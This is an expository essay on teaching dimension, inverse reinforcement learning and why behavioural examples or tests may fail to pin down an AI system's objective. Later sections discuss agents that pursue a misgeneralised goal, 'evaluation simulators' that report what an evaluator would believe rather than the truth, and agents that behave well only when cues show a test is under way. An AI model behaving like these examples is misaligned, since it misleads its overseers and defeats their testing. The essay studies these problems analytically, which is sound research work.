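# Teaching a behaviour versus identifying an internal objective

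## Teaching sets, teaching dimension and objectives

In computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can infer from data, the teaching dimension is the number of well-chosen examples a teacher needs to single out one rule from a known collection of candidates. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, a designer similarly supplies examples of good behaviour for a system to learn from. But she usually wants the system to pursue the right objective as well as reproduce the rule, including in situations she never showed it. This raises the question of whether examples that identify a function also identify the learner's objective.

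### What a teaching set is

Goldman and Kearns (1991), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the measure its standard definition, and their journal version followed in 1995. They start from an instance space X, the set of all inputs, and a hypothesis class C, a set of functions that each answer yes or no on every input. The target is one member of C. An example is an input together with the target's answer to it. As examples arrive, some members of C turn out to disagree with them, and the members that still agree make up the version space. A teaching set for a target c is a set of examples with which c, alone in the class, is consistent. The teaching dimension of c is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is that size for its hardest member:

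TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |T| : T is a teaching set for c }

The standard is exact, so a learner that is right on 99.9% of inputs has not identified the target. Theorists still build on the definition. For example, *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) treats it as a matching that gives each hypothesis its own small labelled sample.

Goldman and Kearns's definition requires that the examples work for any learner whose answer is consistent with them. This prevents a form of cheating described in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), in which teacher and learner agree beforehand on a numbering of the hypotheses and of the inputs. The teacher could then show input number 17, whatever its label, to mean hypothesis number 17, and every hypothesis would need only one example. Goldman and Kearns concede that, under their definition, some rules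 that look easy to teach count as extremely hard.

A small example from Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, shows how a teaching set identifies a rule. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are eleven possible rules, with thresholds θ from 1 to 11, and each answers yes on x when x is at least θ. Suppose the target has threshold 9. The teacher first shows the number 8 with the answer no. This eliminates the eight rules with thresholds of 8 or less, because they answer yes on 8, and leaves thresholds 9, 10 and 11. The teacher then shows the number 9 with the answer yes, which eliminates 10 and 11. These two adjacent examples identify the rule, so the learner can also answer correctly on the eight numbers it never saw.

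A single example would not have been enough, because a yes at x is consistent with every threshold up to x, and a no at x is consistent with every threshold above x. Only the two extreme rules, yes to everything and no to everything, can be taught with one example (yes at 1 and no at 10, respectively). The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2.

Richer classes can also be taught with few examples. Goldman and Kearns show this for monomials, rules that list conditions which must all hold, over n on/off variables. If the target mentions r of the variables, the teacher needs r + 2 examples or n + 1, whichever is smaller. With five variables there are 32 inputs and 243 monomials, and five examples are enough to distinguish the rule "variable 1 off, variables 2 and 5 on" from the other 242. The teacher first shows 01001 and 01111 as positive examples. Variables 3 and 4 differ between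 them, so neither belongs to the rule. She then flips variables 1, 2 and 5 of the first example one at a time. Each flip gives a negative example, so all three variables belong to the rule.

A small teaching set does not always exist. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that monotone formulae of polynomial size (modest-sized expressions built from "and" and "or" without negation) have an exponential teaching dimension. Even when a small teaching set exists, finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general, because it is a covering problem. Each example covers the rivals that differ from the target on that input, and the teacher has to cover them all. If no available example covers a rival, she cannot rule it out, however many examples she gives.

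### What the number depends on

The teaching dimension depends on the class of candidate rules. If we add to the eleven thresholds a rule that returns yes only at 9, the two examples above leave two candidates instead of one, and the teacher has to show 10 as well. If the class contains all 1,024 yes/no functions on the ten numbers, she has to show every number, because for any number she leaves out, another function differs from the target only there.

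Goldman and Kearns give a more extreme example. Their class contains one rule that accepts every input and, for each input, another rule that rejects only that input. To teach the accept-all rule, the teacher must show every input, because each example eliminates only one alternative. The teaching dimension is therefore |C| − 1, the largest possible for a class of that size. Without the accept-all rule, it falls to 1, because a single negative example identifies any of the others. The accept-all rule is very simple, but it takes many examples to teach because every other rule in the class differs from it on just one input. This should worry anyone who wants to teach a system never to do a particular thing, since the alternatives there are systems that do it on exactly one occasion.

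The instance space matters just as much. When it is finite, the teaching dimension is finite too, as *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) points out, because the teacher can at worst show every instance. But if the threshold can be any real number, any finite set of examples leaves a whole interval of possible thresholds between the highest no and the lowest yes. Liu and Zhu conclude that every such threshold has an infinite teaching dimension. Even very simple infinite classes can behave this way. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports one with a VC dimension of 1 (no two inputs can take all four combinations of answers) in which no rule has a finite teaching set. A real-valued threshold can still be taught approximately with two examples. If they sit on either side of the true threshold, at most ε apart,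 they fix it to within ε, however small ε is.

The definitions also let the teacher use any input in the space. If she can show only the numbers 1 to 5, she cannot distinguish the six rules with thresholds 6 to 11, because they all output no on those numbers. The numbers she can show correspond to the reachable situations, and a bound that holds for these gives no information about other situations unless the class links behaviour in the two.

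The bound assumes a learner that only discards inconsistent hypotheses. A learner that also ranks the remaining hypotheses may need fewer examples.

### Teaching and questioning

A learner can also choose its own inputs and ask for the answers, which is called making membership queries. Goldman and Kearns observe that such a learner needs at least as many queries as the teaching dimension. Any series of queries and answers that identifies the target is itself a teaching set, so it must be at least as large as the smallest teaching set.

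In the threshold case the teacher needs two examples and the questioner needs four. Three yes/no answers have only eight possible outcomes, too few to distinguish eleven rules, but four are enough if each question splits the remaining rules about evenly. Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison for thresholds between 0 and 1 with a permitted error of 0.001. A learner there needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 queries, or 2 examples from a teacher. The teacher needs so few because she knows where the boundary lies and can place her examples right beside it. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, linked the number of teaching examples more closely to the number of queries through an extended teaching dimension. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains that in this version the answers may come from a function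 outside the class, and the examples only have to leave at most one member of the class consistent with them. This dimension can characterise how many queries a learner needs.

The same relation applies to testing. Someone who presents situations to a finished AI system and records what it does is making membership queries. However the tests are chosen, identifying the function exactly takes at least as many of them as there are examples in the smallest teaching set. If no finite teaching set exists, no finite series of behavioural tests can identify the function exactly.

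### Rewards and the agents that pursue them

So far the learner has only answered yes or no. An agent acts, and its actions change what happens next. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π gives the agent's action in each state. A reward function R scores the states, and is the usual formal stand-in for an objective. The value of a state under a policy is the reward there plus the expected value of what follows, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

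V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

A policy is optimal when no other policy achieves a higher value in any state. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to learn a policy that earns a lot of reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to the online forum LessWrong, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first systematic treatment of which reward functions fit a given policy. They found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same policy, a difficulty they call degeneracy. It arises whether the observer knows the entire policy or has only a finite number of recorded trajectories. As a heuristic remedy, they favour a reward function under which the observed policy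 outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

Suppose a controller reads the water level in a reservoir on a scale from 1 to 10 and opens a sluice gate at 9 or above. This is the threshold rule from before, and two demonstrations teach it. One reward function that makes this policy optimal penalises floods upstream. Another rewards water that reaches a mill downstream, if the mill can only use the flow from a nearly full reservoir. A third is zero everywhere. Oh derives the condition for optimality in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, the chosen action must lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action does. With zero reward, all values are zero, so every policy meets the condition.

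One can treat reward functions as the hypotheses and demonstrations as the examples. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) describes a learner that starts with a set of candidate objectives and eliminates each one under which the observed behaviour would not have been optimal. The remaining candidates are the version space. In Goldman and Kearns's setting, two hypotheses that agree on every input are the same hypothesis, but two different reward functions can have the same optimal behaviour everywhere. Neither of them then has a teaching set, even an infinite one, and demonstrations can at most identify their behavioural equivalence class, the set of reward functions that share that optimal behaviour.

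### Three targets of identification

"Identifying what the system does" can thus mean several things, and a different kind of rival stands in the way of each.

The least demanding goal is to teach behaviour on the reachable situations. Teaching theory applies directly to this goal if we can specify the hypothesis class, but nobody has done so for a trained neural network. Even with a known class, any finite set of examples may leave some hypotheses that fit every example but differ from the target on other reachable situations, as happens with thresholds on the real line.

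Behaviour in all situations is harder to teach than behaviour in the situations the teacher can demonstrate. Suppose the mill was running during every demonstration the sluice controller received. A controller that serves the mill and one that prevents floods would then open the gate on the same days, but they may act differently on the first day that the mill is idle and the water is high. The instance space now includes the state of the mill as well as the water level, and the teacher can demonstrate only the half in which the mill is running. More demonstrations from that half will not help her teach the controller what to do when the mill is idle.

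The internal objective is a different target again. Two controllers could open the gate in exactly the same situations, even though one forecasts the water level and picks the action that does the least flood damage, while the other looks up its answer in a stored table. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes two notions of objective. A system's behavioural objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour, and arguably even bricks and bottle caps have one. The mesa-objective is the objective that a network uses in its internal optimisation, if it runs one. Because of degeneracy, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the behavioural objective is ambiguous until some convention picks one of them. It is disputed whether there is a further fact about what a system is after, beyond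 everything it would do.

A mild version of this problem arises in teaching theory. A linear classifier computes with a list of numerical weights, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged. Liu and Zhu therefore distinguish between teaching the exact weights and teaching only the boundary between yes and no. For a support vector machine without an offset, a standard linear classifier, one example teaches the boundary. Teaching the exact weights θ* takes λ‖θ*‖² examples, rounded up, where λ is the strength of the learner's penalty on large weights. So a teacher can sometimes determine the learner's weights as well as its behaviour. This is possible here because she knows the learning algorithm completely and the algorithm selects one set of weights among the many that give the same classifications.

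Researchers disagree about whether a designer should aim for a behaviour or a particular internal objective, and about how to achieve either. Some hold that matching behaviour is enough, so it doesn't matter which of several behaviourally equivalent objectives a system has. Others expect the learner's preferences among hypotheses to determine which objective it learns when the examples fit several. Others would widen the range of training environments until rival objectives lead to different actions. Still others think the designer has to look for the objective inside the system.

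## Why examples from reachable situations leave rival objectives standing

The strongest case against fixing an objective by teaching starts with rival objectives that agree with the target on every input the teacher can show. A short proof shows that she cannot rule them out.

### Rivals that agree wherever the teacher can look

X is the instance space, and R is its reachable part. For two hypotheses h and g, D(h, g) is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. An example at input x separates h from g exactly when x is in D(h, g).

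Suppose h and g agree on all of R, so that D(h, g) contains no reachable input. To teach h, the teacher picks any set of examples from R, each with h's answer. Since g gives the same answer on every one of those inputs, g is consistent with the whole set, and the set is not a teaching set for h. This holds for sets of any size, including infinite ones, and it still holds if the learner chooses the inputs instead of the teacher.

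With examples from R, the teacher can at most narrow the hypotheses to the group that agrees with h throughout R. Any hypothesis outside this group differs from h somewhere in R, so showing h's answers for all of R rules it out. A finite selection of these examples may rule out just as many hypotheses, but no selection can rule out more. The teacher can therefore teach h itself only if no other hypothesis agrees with it throughout R.

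The argument also holds for policies that act at random. If h and g give every action the same probability in every reachable situation, any record of behaviour from R is equally likely under both. An observer who updates by Bayes' rule then gets

P(h | data) / P(g | data) = [P(h) / P(g)] × [P(data | h) / P(data | g)] = P(h) / P(g)

so her odds on h against g never move from where they started.

An objective enters this argument through the behaviour it makes optimal. If two reward functions have the same optimal behaviour in every reachable situation, optimal demonstrations from those situations cannot separate them. (The proof still applies when R is the whole instance space, and then it concerns rival objectives that agree in every situation.)

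### A coin and an exit

For example, suppose a coin and an exit can each be at any of the same ten positions. This gives 100 situations, written as pairs (coin, exit). A rule names the position the agent goes to in each situation. The teacher wants the agent to learn the rule "go to the coin", but she can demonstrate it only in the ten situations where the coin is at the exit: (1, 1), (2, 2), ..., (10, 10).

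In situation (4, 4), "go to the coin" and "go to the exit" both send the agent to position 4. The two rules also agree in the other nine reachable situations, so all ten examples fit both rules. Any of the other 90 situations would distinguish them. In (4, 7), for instance, one rule sends the agent to 4 and the other to 7. If these two rules are the only candidates, the teaching dimension over all 100 situations is 1, but a teacher limited to the ten reachable situations cannot teach either rule.

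The exit is only one of many rivals. A rule could always go to the coin or the exit but choose between them differently in different situations. It would have two options in each of the 90 situations where their positions differ, and one option in the other ten. That makes 2^90 such rules, about 1.2 × 10^27, and all of them fit the reachable data. One goes to the coin when the coin is to the left of the exit and to the exit otherwise. Most follow no pattern that anyone could put into words. If the agent may also go to positions with neither coin nor exit, there are 10^100 rules in all, and 10^90 of them fit.

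If the teacher can now show any of the 100 situations, she needs one example to separate "coin" from "exit". But suppose we add a candidate for each of the 90 situations in which the positions differ. The candidate for situation s is the rule "coin, except in s", which goes to the exit in s and to the coin everywhere else. There are now 92 candidates. When the teacher shows the agent going to the coin in s, she eliminates "exit" and the rule whose exception is s, but the other 89 exception rules survive. She therefore needs all 90 examples to teach "coin".

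Each rival rule can be taught with two examples. For "exit", the teacher shows the agent going to the exit in two situations, which is enough because each exception rule sends it there in only one. For "coin, except in s", the teacher shows the agent going to the exit in s and to the coin in any other of the 90 situations. Only the intended rule needs many examples, as with Goldman and Kearns's rule that accepts every input.

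Finally, suppose the two positions can be any whole numbers, so there are infinitely many situations. After any finite number of examples, the teacher still has not shown some situation where the coin and the exit are apart. The rule "go to the coin, except in that situation" fits every example so far. "Coin" therefore has no finite teaching set, even though the teacher can show any situation she likes.

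### Failure of reach and failure of finiteness

The teacher fails for different reasons in these cases. When the coin always lies at the exit, "exit" fits every example she can show. When she can show any situation but there are unboundedly many, some rival fits any finite set of examples, although she can eliminate any particular rival with the right example. Showing s, for instance, eliminates the rule with its exception in s.

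In terms of disagreement sets, reach fails when D(h, g) contains no reachable input for some rival g. Finiteness fails when D(h, g) contains a reachable input for every rival g, but no finite set of inputs includes one from every D(h, g). A teacher may face both problems at once.

For any given set of tests, some badly behaved AI system could pass them all. It doesn't follow that one such system could pass every possible test, or that testing is pointless. If the only limitation is that the number of tests is finite, each new test eliminates some rival objectives, and random tests limit how often the remaining ones can go wrong. If the tests come only from situations where a rival behaves as intended, more tests from those situations can't rule it out, but a single test from outside them may be enough.

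If the examples leave rival objectives standing because they cover only reachable situations, the teacher needs access to new situations. If they do so because there are only finitely many examples, she needs to limit the class of candidate objectives or settle for less than exact identification.

### Black-box machines

Edward Moore proved a version of the finiteness result for machines in 1956. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states and, given an input, produces an output and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. The experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes Moore's original statement that, for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines, "experimentally distinguishable" from the first, on which the experiment would have had the same outcome. Some further experiment would distinguish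 each of these rivals from the first machine, so the ambiguity arises because the experiment is finite.

In Moore's proof, the transitions that the experimenter has seen may be all there are, or they may be part of a larger machine with states she has not yet visited. A machine that has output 0 a thousand times in a row may have a single state and output 0 for ever, or it may be a counter with 1,001 states that outputs 1 on the next input. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) states the consequence that the next output of any black box can be a complete surprise. As Fields points out, finite observation gives a lower bound on the number of states but never an upper bound.

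The problem becomes solvable if something other than the examples gives us an upper bound on the number of states. Suppose we know that the machine above has at most 1,000 states and accepts only one kind of input. If its first 1,000 outputs are all 0, it will always output 0, because by then it has passed through every state it will ever enter.

In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis describe how engineers use such a bound. The tester has a complete specification, a machine with n states and p possible inputs, and wants to know whether a black box implements it. Without assumptions this is impossible, because for any test sequence, some faulty machine would pass. The usual assumption is that faults do not add states, so the black box has at most n. Suppose the tester can also reliably reset the black box. For each state in the specification, she resets it, enters the inputs that should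 lead to that state, and then enters short sequences that produce different outputs from different states. If all the outputs are right, the black box has at least n distinct states that match the specification, and by assumption it has no others. She then checks every transition in the same way. The whole test has length of order pn³, and in general no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

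A checking sequence of this kind is a teaching set for the specified machine in the class of machines with at most n states. Besides this limit on size, Lee and Yannakakis assume that the specification has a path from every state to every other, since otherwise the test may be unable to reach some states. They also assume that the machine does not change during the experiment, which would not hold for an AI system that keeps learning.

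Identifying an unknown machine can take a long test even when the number of states is bounded, as Yannakakis (2006) illustrates with a machine built like a combination lock. A lock with a six-digit code needs only a handful of states, but there are a million possible codes. Each key press completes at most one of them, so a tester may need about a million presses to open the lock. A teacher who knows the code can demonstrate it with six. But if she wants to teach that no code opens a machine, and every such lock is among the candidates, she has to enter all million codes.

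Fields argues that, in physics, Moore's theorem does not rule out knowledge gained from experience. Scientists can still build models that assume a system has only the degrees of freedom they have observed, and revise the models when something new turns up, but they cannot claim that observation has shown a model to be complete. Revising a model after a surprise helps less with an AI system if the first surprise would be a disaster.

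### Simple rules with enormous teaching sets

Even fairly simple candidates can cause trouble, so a limit on complexity can fail badly at removing rivals. Servedio showed that monotone formulae of modest size have an exponential teaching dimension, settling a question that Goldman and Kearns had left open.

A construction similar to the exception rules shows how this happens. Suppose a rule for 30 pairs of on/off variables requires at least one variable in every pair to be on. If we choose one variable from each pair, the rule accepts the input in which those 30 are on and the other 30 are off. A rival rule that also requires at least one of the other 30 to be on rejects this input. The two rules agree on every other input, because any other input that satisfies the original rule must have at least one of the other 30 variables on.

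There are 2^30 ways to choose one variable from each pair, which gives more than a billion rivals. Each rival differs from the intended rule on a single input, and that input is different for each rival, so the teacher has to show every one of those inputs to rule out all the rivals. Yet each rival is only 50% longer than the intended rule, so no sensible limit on length would keep the rule and exclude its rivals. The exceptions follow from simple rules and don't have to be written in by hand.

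Servedio also showed that even computing the length of the shortest teaching sequence is intractable in general for another natural class, intersections of two halfspaces (the regions where two linear conditions both hold).

When there are infinitely many inputs, the teacher may be unable to find out whether a finite teaching set exists. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computable class of yes/no functions, whether its teaching dimension is finite. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it ever stops. For each program M, Caro starts with all functions on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that answer yes only finitely often, then sets the answer to no at every number n for which M has halted within n steps. If M halts after exactly K steps, only the answers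 at the first K numbers can still vary, so the teaching dimension is K. If M never halts, the teaching dimension is infinite. An algorithm that decided whether the dimension is finite would therefore also decide whether M halts.

Caro proves the same for single functions, using a simpler class. Each rule answers no up to some number and yes from then on, except for one rule that always answers no. If the numbers are days and "yes" means misbehaviour, each rule is a system that starts misbehaving on a particular day, except for one that never does. Any finite run of good days also fits a system that starts misbehaving the next day. The system that never misbehaves is the only one without a finite teaching set. Caro shows that no algorithm can decide, for every function in this class, whether it has a finite teaching set.

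Caro rules out only a procedure that works for all computable classes. We can still work out the answer for many particular classes, as we did for the coin.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, extend the reach argument to trained agents. They model the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph linking chance events, the agent's decisions and a utility, the score that training rewards. A distributional shift changes how likely some chance events are, as when a weather-reporting system receives reports from a hotter country. They define an agent as a map from each possible shift to a policy. An agent is robustly capable on a set S of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them.

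The argument depends on two definitions. Training on S is ambiguous between utilities U and Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution in S, which Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some shift, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. In the coin example, U could reward reaching the coin and Ũ reaching the exit, with S covering only the ten situations where the two coincide.

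Their Lemma 1 assumes that a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to the training utility U. If the training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may then output an agent that shows goal misgeneralisation, meaning that it stays competent in new situations but pursues another goal. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every possible shift. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U on all of S, so training may output it. It also does very badly by U under some shift outside S, since the two utilities diverge substantially.

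Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a system to report what it believes, even about matters its developers cannot observe. They count an answer as honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. An honest agent and an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, earn the same reward as long as the evaluator is right.

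In their example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If every label in the training data is right, the agent may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. Theorem 5.2 generalizes this. If the evaluator never errs on the training distributions but errs on some other distribution, and if training is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, then training may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

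An example consists of an input and an answer, and a teacher who lacks either one cannot give it. The coin teacher lacked the input, because they could not produce the situation (4, 7). The developers may well be able to produce code with a subtle fault, but they cannot supply the correct label.

Mistakes in the training labels make this problem worse. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. (The theorem needs further assumptions about the environment, for instance that the agent's answer affects only its reward.) If the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, an agent loses reward whenever it honestly reports that bug. The examples then favour the rival objective, and adding more from the same engineer strengthens the pressure towards it.

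These results depend heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If training may output any capable agent, the proof only has to show that the agent with the wrong goal is capable, which it does. The abstract omits this condition when it concludes that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 would not apply if developers had good reason to think that their method favours honest agents over simulators. The theorem also gives no probability for either outcome. Neither theorem addresses whether real learners are indifferent, which depends on their inductive bias.

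The result implies that more capability would not solve the problem. The evaluation simulator already gets the best possible score on every training distribution, so a developer who selects for higher scores cannot select against it. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, an agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore still rewards honest ones where developers can check the answers.

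### Agents that can tell when someone is testing them

The same problem arises for someone who tests a finished system. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers an evaluator who observes a finite set of interaction histories and wants to infer a hypothesis θ about how the agent behaves across all histories. The agent's policy may depend on the history h and on a signal z, such as the style of the prompts, that carries some information about whether an evaluation is under way. The agent need not represent that it is being tested.

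Theorem 1 assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories, that the class of hypotheses includes some whose policies depend on the signal, and that two hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that coincide on the evaluated histories but diverge on others. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to the evaluated histories can distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of an observed history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the agent's responses, averaged over the values that the signal takes during evaluation. Each factor is the same under θ and θ′, so every possible test result is equally probable under both.

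The third assumption already assumes most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility. The argument for the assumption is that the hypotheses compatible with a finite set of observations of a large language model are so varied that some will diverge in situations that weren't observed. That is plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a model.

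A signal that shows when testing is happening can leave rival objectives standing even after a tester has checked every situation she can reach. Suppose she can place the coin and the exit in any of 100 arrangements, but a lamp is on whenever she is testing. The lamp is part of the situation, so there are 200 situations, and she can reach only the 100 in which it is on. The rule "coin while the lamp is on, exit otherwise" passes all 100 tests. Without the lamp, testing all 100 arrangements would have caught any deviation.

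Santos-Grueiro gives a similar example of an agent that must cross a grid with patches of deadly lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. A third, which aims to save steps, takes the safe path when there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut when there are few. The second agent is fragile, while the third uses the guardrails as a cue to pursue a different aim, but they can behave identically throughout the test. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that a system can comply when a test is explicit and do so less reliably when it is not.

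A further result limits how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let R now stand for the regime, with testing and use equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much those observations reveal about the regime. The total variation distance V between the agent's actions in the two regimes, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, then satisfies

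V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

If the agent's observations reveal nothing about the regime, its behaviour cannot depend on it. Testers can therefore aim to make tests resemble real use, which leaves less room for the agent to behave differently in the two. But the bound scales with the square root of the leaked information, so it is weak for small leaks. With I(Z; R) at 0.01 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), actions may still differ by up to 14 percentage points. Even a test that the agent cannot detect covers only a finite number of cases.

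### The reply that the class is small

Defenders of teaching can reply that the very large numbers above come from very large classes, and nobody thinks an agent might follow any of 2^90 arbitrary rules. One example was enough when there were two candidates and every situation was reachable, and the teaching dimension is small for many sensible classes.

The mathematics of this reply is correct, but a small class doesn't help if the reachable situations can't separate its rules. A class needs at least two rules for there to be anything to teach. "Coin" and "exit" are only two, and the ten reachable situations still could not separate them. Now suppose the class has ten rules of the form "go k places to the right of the coin", with k from 0 to 9 and position 10 followed by position 1. A single reachable example identifies the rule: if the agent goes to 4 in situation (4, 4), then k is 0. These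 ten rules are easier to teach than the other two because any two of the ten that agree on the reachable situations agree everywhere. The teacher needs a class with this property, and its size matters less.

The larger difficulty is justifying the restriction. Examples can refute a proposed class by showing an answer that none of its members gives, but they cannot show that the learner has no candidates outside the class. Any outside rule that agrees with the target on the reachable situations fits the examples equally well. A teacher who concludes from the ten examples that the agent follows "coin" has assumed, without evidence from those examples, that "exit" was never a candidate.

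A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) different settings, so the class of functions it can compute is finite, and so is the teaching dimension of that class. But the only general bound on the teaching dimension of a finite class is the size of the class minus one, which is too large to be useful here. The bound also assumes that the teacher can reach every situation on which the candidate functions differ.

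Engineers who test a circuit against its specification have a better basis for their assumption, because they know the design and have some idea of what kinds of fault can occur. For a trained agent, the corresponding knowledge would have to come from its learning process or its internals. A finite set of examples could then be enough, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as that knowledge.

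### What random testing establishes

A tester who gives up on exact identification can still learn something useful from a finite number of tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on situations drawn at random from some distribution. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

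because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. She needs no hypothesis class for this and no assumption about how the system works inside.

Random testing is a good way to check a system when there are too many situations to test them all. If there are 100 situations, a rule with one exception fails on 1% of uniformly random tests, and about 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. If the number of situations is unlimited, some rule with exceptions will always fit the results, but the tester can be confident that the exceptions are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million random tests without a failure.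 A system that fails at that rate and handles 100 million requests a day still fails about 100 times a day, and this limit on the failure rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones. If developers repair the system after each failure and rerun the same tests, a clean result no longer supports the limit, so they need fresh tests.

The bound does not cover situations that the tests cannot reach. If all the tests come from the ten situations in which the coin lies at the exit, the rule "exit" passes them all, and the bound on its failure rate shrinks towards zero as the number of tests, n, grows. But the bound holds only for those ten situations, and the rule fails in all of the other 90.

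We can put a number on the damage. Suppose that in use a fraction q of situations comes from outside the tested distribution, and the rest come from within it. If the tester knows nothing about how the system behaves outside, the best upper bound she can give on its overall failure rate is roughly

(1 − q) · 3/n + q

With 10,000 clean tests and q at 5%, this comes to 5.03%. More tests can shrink the 0.03%, but the other 5% stays until she can test the situations it comes from or has some other reason to trust the system there.

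## The view that matching behaviour is the right target

A teacher who cannot single out the true objective may still be able to teach everything the task requires. On this view, she should aim to teach the behaviour, and the other objectives that fit her examples do no harm as long as they all produce that behaviour.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this view into their definition of the teaching problem. They seek the fewest demonstrations that lead the learner to a reward function whose optimal policy does about as well as the teacher's, as measured by the teacher's reward function. They set aside a "naive formulation", which seeks the fewest demonstrations from which the learner can recover the teacher's own reward function, because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy.

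### Policy loss and equivalent rewards

Brown and Niekum work with rewards that are weighted sums of features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if a cell is grey and 0 if it is not. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s). The features can be complicated functions of the state, so this form is less restrictive than it seems.

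Let μ_π be the total of each feature that an agent expects to collect under policy π, with later steps discounted as usual. The value of the policy is then w · μ_π. If the teacher's weights are w\* and the learner ends up with ŵ, the policy loss is

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\* · (μ_π\* − μ_π̂)

where π\* is optimal for w\* and π̂ is optimal for ŵ. A loss of zero means that the learner earns as much of the teacher's reward as the teacher does, whatever its own weights are.

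Ng and Russell found the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy π, here the set of weights for which π is optimal. Let μ(s, a) be the expected feature totals for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Then π is optimal for w exactly when

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that π may take there and every alternative b. Each inequality cuts the space of weights in two along a flat boundary through the origin and keeps one half. The equivalence class is the region that lies in all of these half-spaces, a cone with its tip at zero. A demonstration yields the same inequalities, but only for the states and actions it contains, so it leaves a cone at least as large as the one for the whole policy.

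### A grid with one grey cell

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and finishes at the upper left cell. The middle cell of the top row is grey, and the other five cells are white. The reward has two weights, w₀ for white cells and w₁ for grey, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The teacher's policy avoids the grey cell, so from the top right it takes the agent down, left twice and then up.

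Most of Ng and Russell's inequalities turn out to be redundant here, and two remain:

w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539 w₀

If white cells had a positive reward, the agent would do better to stay on the grid and collect it than to finish, which explains why w₀ cannot be positive. The other inequality comes from comparing two routes from the top right. The detour passes through five white cells, counting both ends, and the direct route passes through a white cell, the grey cell and the final white one. The detour is at least as good when

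w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, and the bracket equals 2.539. So the policy makes sense only if a grey cell costs at least about two and a half times as much as a white one.

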